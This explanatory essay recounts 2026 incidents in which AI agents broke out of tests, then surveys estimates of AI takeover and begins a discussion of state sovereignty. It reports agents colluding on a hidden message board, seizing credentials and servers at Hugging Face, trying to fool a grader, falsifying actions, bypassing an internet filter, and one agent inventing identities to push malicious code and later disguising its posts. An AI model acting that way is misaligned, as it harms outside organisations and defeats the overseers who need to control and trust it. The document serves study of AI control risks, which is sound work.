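On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and shared them. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's own servers, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents that had already spent several hours on the message board took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

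### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, so the investigators could read their stated purposes. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their answers, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

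Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The reasoning of 97 agents mentioned learning about the grader or gaining access to it, and that of 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The first purpose appeared to be the main one for about 60% of the agents, and the second for about 30%. The two purposes often overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

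Early press reports gave a more innocent explanation for the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers and might not have considered this cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right, but the records published in August show that many agents recognised the limits they were crossing. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the test's target server. Investigators checked a sample of the records for any agent that had concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the task, and found none.

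Some agents refused to join in, including one that described the activity on the message board as "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no more authority than the agent it was instructing.

The agents also did things that seeking a high score does not explain. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. Some that were running out of computing budget agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which agents learned to cooperate on shared tasks. It also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting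 credentials for the group.

### How it ended

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software store, the security team took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, and tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

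The attack then lost momentum early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their credentials had failed, told the others, and waited for access to return.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had not yet noticed that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had gained administrator control of a group of machines in the company's research network. The next day, OpenAI linked those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

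By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reported removing the footholds it found, but this does not prove that it found them all.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Stopping one agent is therefore not enough if it has left things that later agents can find and use.

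This was a bounded loss of control, the middle grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, between deviation and strict loss. It was more serious than the outage at Amazon because the harm reached another company and lasted for days. But people regained control within two weeks, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. The scale has no precise boundaries, so this grade is a judgement.

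### The British institute's tests

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

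Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

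AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. This only partly explains their behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it has mixed evidence on how far the agents recognised that their targets were real.

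The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The incident was a deviation, because the harmful attempts failed and the institute could end them once it noticed them. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

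### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a test environment run by an outside company. They were supposed to attack fictional targets. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, blames a misconfigured test. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model were involved, and each behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

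The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents at once could expect a case or two each time. The firm cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

The slow discovery of the breaches is more worrying than their number, because an owner cannot correct a breach it does not know about, even if it could easily switch the system off. The earliest breach dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The company suspended its cyber tests that day, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations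 During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches.

The breaches belong at the lower end of bounded loss because the models entered outsiders' working systems, and the harm had spread beyond the test before Anthropic intervened. This did not happen in AISI's failed attempts. The breaches could arguably be called deviations instead, since the models apparently assumed they were in a simulation and Anthropic could suspend its tests within a day.

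### Whether this resembled a takeover attempt

Much of the record supports Christiano's comparison of the Hugging Face case with a takeover attempt. Christiano and Wiblin say the agents ended up controlling the machines that ran their own test, but did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

The agents first pursued a test score, then turned their attention to the grader, and then collected any access that might be useful. Of the 100 in the sample, 66 mentioned a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in their reasoning. This behaviour, which the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, appeared outside a laboratory game.

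The agents' attempts at deception fit less well. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified actions in at least 96 of the records. But these were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. The British case came closer to what Christiano says was missing at OpenAI, because the agent tried to deceive a human maintainer who stood in the way of its goal. Two elements of a takeover attempt had therefore appeared within weeks, though in different systems, and neither agent is known to have sought lasting power.

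The strongest evidence against Christiano's comparison is how the agents behaved once the break-in stopped being useful. The agent that had given out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seems to have lost interest, although its run also ended soon afterwards. A system that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to lose interest in a company it had just broken into.

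A reader commenting on an essay by one of the investigators, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, offers a simpler explanation. In the reader's view, the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader helped it do so. This is probably right about the motive, but it is only partly reassuring. The takeover argument assumes only that a system will break rules to reach an ordinary goal, and about 700 agents did so here. We don't know how far such agents would go if the goal required more, and the investigators did not study whether these agents would have done anything worse.

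OpenAI's figures support those who blame weak security. The company says that when it repeated the same test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial product, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI ran these tests itself after the event, when it knew what to look for, so the safeguards might work less well against something new. It had also tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about.

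The safeguards were off because developers and governments want to know the worst a model can do before it is released, and they will have the same reason to remove safeguards in future tests. For now, some of the greatest risk may therefore be inside the institutions that are trying to measure it. A state that tests models for its own military or intelligence services would face the same problem, probably with less outside scrutiny.

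The intrusion is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the new models, though a few commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face had reported it to the police before knowing the source, and AISI, which has no products to sell, described similar behaviour. OpenAI's account also includes embarrassing details that an advertisement would leave out.

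None of these incidents produced machine power. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, AISI ended its runs, and OpenAI switched off its model and later paused some training. But the agents at OpenAI had internet access for 11 days before an alert led to their discovery. The damage in that time stayed limited largely because of what the agents happened to be looking for and an interruption that nobody appears to have planned.

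### How much of the developers' work AI now does

An owner can lose control without a break-in if it comes to depend on AI to build and check AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the programming work, because it leaves out deciding what to build, rejecting bad versions and checking the result, which people may still have done.

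In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure more closely related to control. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic did the measurement itself, using its own models as raters. The share probably did rise, since rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the exact figure deserves little weight until outsiders can repeat the measurement.

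Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a system can write nearly all the code for a project and still be unable to judge whether the research is any good.

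Any claim about whether this work will speed up AI development itself is a forecast. BetaKit reports that Christiano thinks AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and that he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and that a shortage of computing power slows it more. Mathematicians can check a proof on paper, but testing a new way to train a model usually takes an expensive experiment.

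The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack itself depended on AI. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand records to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious.

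The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no team of people could have read the material in the time available, so the investigators used the agents anyway and checked what they could. They warned readers that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

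## How likely the shift is: what holds control in place, and the estimates

OpenAI regained control of its agents in July 2026 partly because it owned the computers they ran on and could switch them off. Most owners still have that power. AI systems also need people to supply and repair their hardware, and unreliable products lose customers. Rival systems can monitor one another, and law and habit keep people in charge. Any estimate of the chance that control will pass to machines is partly a guess about how long these protections will last.

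### Chips, power and repairs

People still run the supply chain behind every AI system. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. An AI system that seized a data centre and drove out the technicians would soon start to lose chips.

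This would slow a takeover but might not prevent one. Meta's software handled nearly all of those stoppages by itself, and only three needed significant work from engineers, though someone still had to replace broken parts. A large data centre could lose chips for a long time before it became useless. The system might also not need to drive anyone out, because technicians could keep working for pay, under threat, or without knowing who was giving the orders.

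A system's need for human labour restrains it only if people are willing to withhold that labour together. In a state that depends on its AI system, they would have good reason not to. The engineers who maintain the tax and welfare system in the earlier example know that pensions will stop if they walk out, so they will keep it running, and the power company will keep supplying it with electricity for the same reason. The system will depend on them as much as before, but this will give them no say in its decisions.

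### The pauses of 2026

Owners can also stop a system on purpose, and AI companies did this several times in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

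On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

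A few days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions slowed OpenAI in a race with well-funded rivals, so they are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and had to stop another run 23 days later. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint", since the companies still have considerable power to define the risks and set the terms of outside scrutiny.

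The larger difficulty for a state is that hardly anyone depended on what OpenAI stopped. A firm that shelves an unreleased model loses sales, but no hospital or ministry loses a service it already had. Britain pays about 13 million state pensions, most of them every four weeks. If an AI system made those payments and the government stopped it for two weeks, as long as OpenAI's first pause, about 6.5 million people would miss a payment. A minister who knew the system was making mistakes might still decide to leave it on. We can therefore learn a good deal from the pauses about models in development, but very little about a system that has replaced the people who used to do its work.

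Switching off one copy of a model also does not stop copies elsewhere. thezvi argues that no company could protect a model's weights from a hostile state while the model was running across the data centres of three large cloud providers. A model kept inside the company would be easier to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. In one ending of his scenario, developers pause by themselves at the last minute and solve alignment. He calls this a "terrifying path" and does not recommend it.

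Even without theft, the people who would have to agree to a shutdown might not. BetaKit reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could disrupt attempts to coordinate one, and that anyone who gave up such systems while rivals kept theirs would run a risk.

### Customers, rivals and the law

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety partly explains these results.

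They also give social media as an example where the market failed. Companies arguably put too little effort into making their recommendation algorithms safe, and competition from TikTok led them to put in even less. It is easy to blame a car company for a crash but very hard to show that an algorithm damaged someone's health or a country's politics.

Government services resemble social media more than cars in this respect. A benefit claimant cannot switch welfare agencies the way a passenger who distrusts one taxi firm can call another. The customer is the ministry that buys the software, which may care more about its budget than about mistakes that affect other people. Robodebt continued for years under those conditions.

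Competition between AI systems might restrain them even where customers cannot. Prakash Narayanan, an AI commentator and former investor (not the computer scientist), argues this in a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He calls AI a "multiplayer game" and thinks the market will keep any single system from taking control of the future, because somebody has to pay for every data centre.

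Rival systems are a good check only if they fail in different ways. Suppose three AI monitors watch a government's network and each misses 10% of intrusions. If their mistakes are independent, only one intrusion in a thousand gets past all three. But if they learned from similar data and all miss the same 5% of intrusions, about 50 times as many get through. The systems might also cooperate, as the agents at OpenAI did when they were supposed to work alone. And even if rival systems kept one another in check perfectly, people would not necessarily be in charge.

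Law still firmly constrains the owners. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. In July, those limits prevented Hugging Face from using the models to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese ones. But the release condition shows that a government could set terms for the most powerful AI companies and get them to comply.

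Habit and regulation also slow the spread of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives regulation as a very strong reason to expect a long gap between building human-level AI and using it everywhere. But such a system could do the work of the IT staff who would normally install it, so a company might sign a contract one day and have the AI begin to integrate itself the next. Slow institutions give people more time to notice problems before they depend on a system, but they would also make the system harder to remove once it was part of the routine. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of delaying its replacement are well known.

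### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these protections into a general argument that people can stay in control of very capable AI. They compare AI to electricity in importance, but call it "normal" because they expect it to affect society through the same slow process as other general-purpose technologies. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet.

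Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restated the thesis in September 2025. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and firms have many chances to intervene after a new model appears. Even an AI system that could improve its own design would still face external limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, a licensing rule or a customer who refuses to share passwords.

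The argument relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. A model that understands electricity grids better than any engineer gains power over a grid only when somebody connects it to the switches, or when it manages to connect itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit. They ask where people can break the chain that leads from greater capability to greater power, and from greater power to loss of control.

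People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, usually doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, or making sure it would use power well. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is too fragile to rely on and would rather keep the system from gaining power. Their methods mostly come from older engineering. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit, and design its actions so that people can undo them. They have little faith in human approval of every decision, because either reviewers start approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business.

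They also doubt that AI will surpass people by as much as others expect, as long as the people have AI tools too. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters a great deal for control, because a system that could persuade a technician to do anything would not need to bypass the circuit breaker.

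Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that evolution never selected people for skill in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with people who use tools, and that chance limits forecasting accuracy however much computation is used. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result is impressive but does not quite refute the prediction about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that use charitable gifts, since people often give willingly. Such tests don't show whether AI could persuade an engineer to betray her employer, which is difficult to test ethically.

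Another critic, oliviahelens, argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first. In a version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, the critic also expects events to falsify the predictions on forecasting and persuasion. The objection about gradual effects is sound, but it weakens the forecast of a slow transition more than the advice to limit what AI systems can reach, which would be sensible at any speed.

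Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a dangerous system would not get far enough to do much harm. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail its early trials, and no one would then put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for clumsy systems but less well for a system that behaves during testing and misbehaves later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. The problem is no longer hypothetical, because the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to fool the test itself.

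The argument's largest weakness, for a state, is that owners may choose to give capable systems power. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Tim Cook. If that is right, even the future he calls normal involves delegating a great deal to AI. The original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Air defence and nuclear warning are among the systems a state would find hardest to switch off, so the argument omits some of the cases that matter most here.

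In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology said that controlling AI without aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it was less confident, though still cautiously optimistic that control could keep pace with capability if firms and governments invested enough. The distinction between capability and power still holds, but it now depends on a level of investment that nobody has yet made.

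### What people have estimated

Christiano's estimate is the most alarming, and the easiest to misquote because it is conditional. In his lecture, published with Wiblin, he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest path. He still thinks the risk is exceptionally high with realistic policies, and that much of it falls within three years, but he gave no number for that case.

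Christiano separately estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, without any slowing. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by thezvi, describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported a looser estimate, a "real chance" of such systems within six to 18 months. Such a system might never try to overthrow a government, and Christiano puts the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. These figures fit together fairly well, since a one-in-three chance multiplied by a coin flip is about 17%.

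His earlier estimates measured different things. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, without assuming that people would take the fastest path. In 2021 he told AXRP that failure to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That is an average loss, which can't be read as a probability of takeover because a 20% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of one fifth give the same figure.

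Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, discussed the path to AI takeover with Patel in August 2026. StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that he puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. He expects AI to be able to do all AI research by about 2030 or 2031, after which four or five years of progress could happen in one.

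Larger groups have given lower figures. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The survey is now three years old, and its respondents had not yet seen agents break into another company's servers.

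In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. This is a reason to trust their timing less, though forecasters can misjudge the pace of AI progress and still be right that people will keep control of it.

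| Estimate | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | AI takeover | None stated | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Christiano and Wiblin |
| About 33% | Superintelligence exists | One year | Development does not slow | thezvi |
| Nearer 10% than 1% | Loss of control to AI | One year | None | thezvi |
| 22% | AI takeover | None stated | None | Christiano (2023) |
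| 35–40% | Some form of AI takeover | By 2040 | None | StationLM |
| About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Carlsmith |
| 5% (median) | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None | Grace and colleagues |
| 0.38% and 3% (medians) | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 0% | Death of all humans because of AI | By 2050 | None | Shapira |

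### Carlsmith's calculation

Most of these people give a single number without showing how they reached it. Carlsmith is an exception, because he assigned a probability to each of the six claims in his argument and multiplied them.

| Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
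| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Raising both the third and fifth probabilities from 40% to 60% would increase the result to 11.6%, and lowering both to 20% would reduce it to 1.3%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about either probability.

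Firms now sell agents that plan, and they compete fiercely to improve them, so someone in 2026 might treat the first two claims in Carlsmith's estimate as almost certain. Setting both to 100% nearly doubles his estimate, to 9.9%, without changing his view of whether AI systems would seek power or whether people could stop them. Part of what looks like growing pessimism about control may therefore be a change of mind about how soon capable AI will arrive.

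Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, which is why the probabilities can be multiplied. The fifth, for example, assumes that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. That might lower the estimate, because such a disaster would alarm every government, or raise it, because systems that could do so much damage would be hard to stop. Someone who judges each claim by itself can get a badly wrong result.

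Suppose three claims all depend on whether AI is hard to control, and there is an even chance that it is. Each claim has a 90% chance of being true if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each claim therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the claims tend to be true together, so the chance that all three hold is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%, nearly three times as much.

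The number of steps also affects the estimate, because each extra claim lowers the product unless it is certain. An argument can therefore seem less likely just because its author divided it more finely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same argument differently and adds the precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith tried to correct for such effects by restating his argument with three claims, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six claims.

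His estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the inputs, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after he first released the report, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. A reader's comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggests that social pressure may have kept the original figure low. That is speculation, and he could also have raised the figure because AI improved faster than he expected.

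### Why the numbers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because people were estimating different things. Prakash Narayanan, one of the least worried people in the table, says that his chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", but Shapira reports that he also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded by then in favour of silicon. He does not count that outcome as doom, although most of the others in the table would consider it a catastrophe.

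Small changes of wording also affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median doubled to 10%. Yet this is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a survey whose median can double with a change of wording does not measure anything very precisely.

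Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how fast people expect AI to advance. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel's prediction that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive in three to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. Daily.dev's *Import AI 453* reports that one forecaster doubled his estimate in 2026 and now gives a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who expects these advances to take 60 years will give a low chance of takeover by 2040, even if he thinks people would have no hope of controlling such AI once it arrived.

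The AI incidents of 2026 have not settled how likely the shift is, because people disagree about what they show. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats them as confirmation of old arguments, and says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that observers first discussed the same behaviour as agents getting round safeguards. People who blame poor security will expect better security to lower the risk, while those who blame how developers train AI will expect the risk to rise with each new model.

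Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that nobody has good grounds for any of these numbers. An insurer can work from records of past car accidents and a poker player from the rules of the game, but there is no comparable record of past AI takeovers and no exact model of one. They contrast this with astronomers' estimate in early 2025 that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which was based on measurements, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, also objects to false precision and recommends examining each path to disaster instead.

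Christiano agrees with them that there is no reference class or quantitative model, and says that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. Such figures can still be useful, because a government has to decide how much to spend on a danger even when it cannot measure it. His estimates are probably most useful for comparing his own answers under different conditions. A minister can learn more from the difference between his estimates for the fastest path and a more careful one than from either number alone, because the difference shows how much one well-informed person thinks policy could change the outcome.

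### Why delegation and dependence are missing

Almost every estimate in the table concerns a takeover, extinction or a catastrophe for all humanity. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases that do not centre on AI systems seeking power, including those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. None of these forecasts would cover the state that cannot correct or switch off its own tax system, because no system has attacked it, nobody has died and neighbouring countries are unaffected. The survey question about disempowerment comes closest, but it concerns permanent disempowerment of the whole species, as severe as extinction.

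Delegation and dependence are also harder to turn into a yes-or-no question than a takeover, which people could at least agree had happened. Gradual loss of influence has no obvious date and means different things to different people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, covers ten views of gradual disempowerment, and forecasters who accepted different views might reasonably give different estimates.

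The routes also affect one another, so leaving two of them out makes the estimates for the third less reliable. Sabotaging a company's security is easier for AI systems that already do most of the security work, and coercing a population is easier for systems that already run the police. Someone who expects governments to delegate widely should therefore rate takeover as more likely than someone who expects caution, even if they agree about the technology.

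Forecasters could ask narrower questions, such as whether, by 2035, any country with more than ten million people will be unable to pay its welfare benefits for 30 days without its main AI system. Defining the terms would take some work, and governments might refuse to publish what they know. But forecasters could start from records of past computer failures and changes of supplier, while they have no such records for a takeover.

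## What an owning state would lose: sovereignty taken apart

A country that could no longer pay welfare benefits without its main AI system might still have an army, a parliament and a seat at the United Nations. It would have lost something, but the usual definition of sovereignty, as supreme authority at home and independence from outside powers, doesn't make clear what. Political theorists have divided sovereignty into parts that a state can lose separately, and machine power would damage some of them much more than others.

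### What makes a state sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), published in the aftermath of a civil war, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial person, meaning one that speaks and acts for others. He called whoever acts on someone else's behalf the actor, and whoever owns the action the author. A crowd becomes a state when its members agree to let one man or one assembly act for them all, and to treat those actions as their own.

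A state has always acted through others, and an AI system that sends out tax demands looks like one more actor. Hobbes says an overseer can act for an inanimate thing, such as a bridge or a hospital, but the thing cannot be an author because it cannot authorise anybody. He did not consider the opposite case, in which a thing acts for people. By his rules, an actor binds its author only within the limits of its commission, so software would have no authority beyond what the state had given it.

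Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) offers a more factual test. Weber, a German sociologist, defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Anyone else, such as a nightclub bouncer, may use force only as far as the state permits.

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four of them:

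- Domestic sovereignty is accepted authority within a country, together with the ability to regulate what happens there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the country's borders.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authorities. Krasner came to prefer the name "Vattelian", after the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 had almost nothing to do with the idea.
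- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states.

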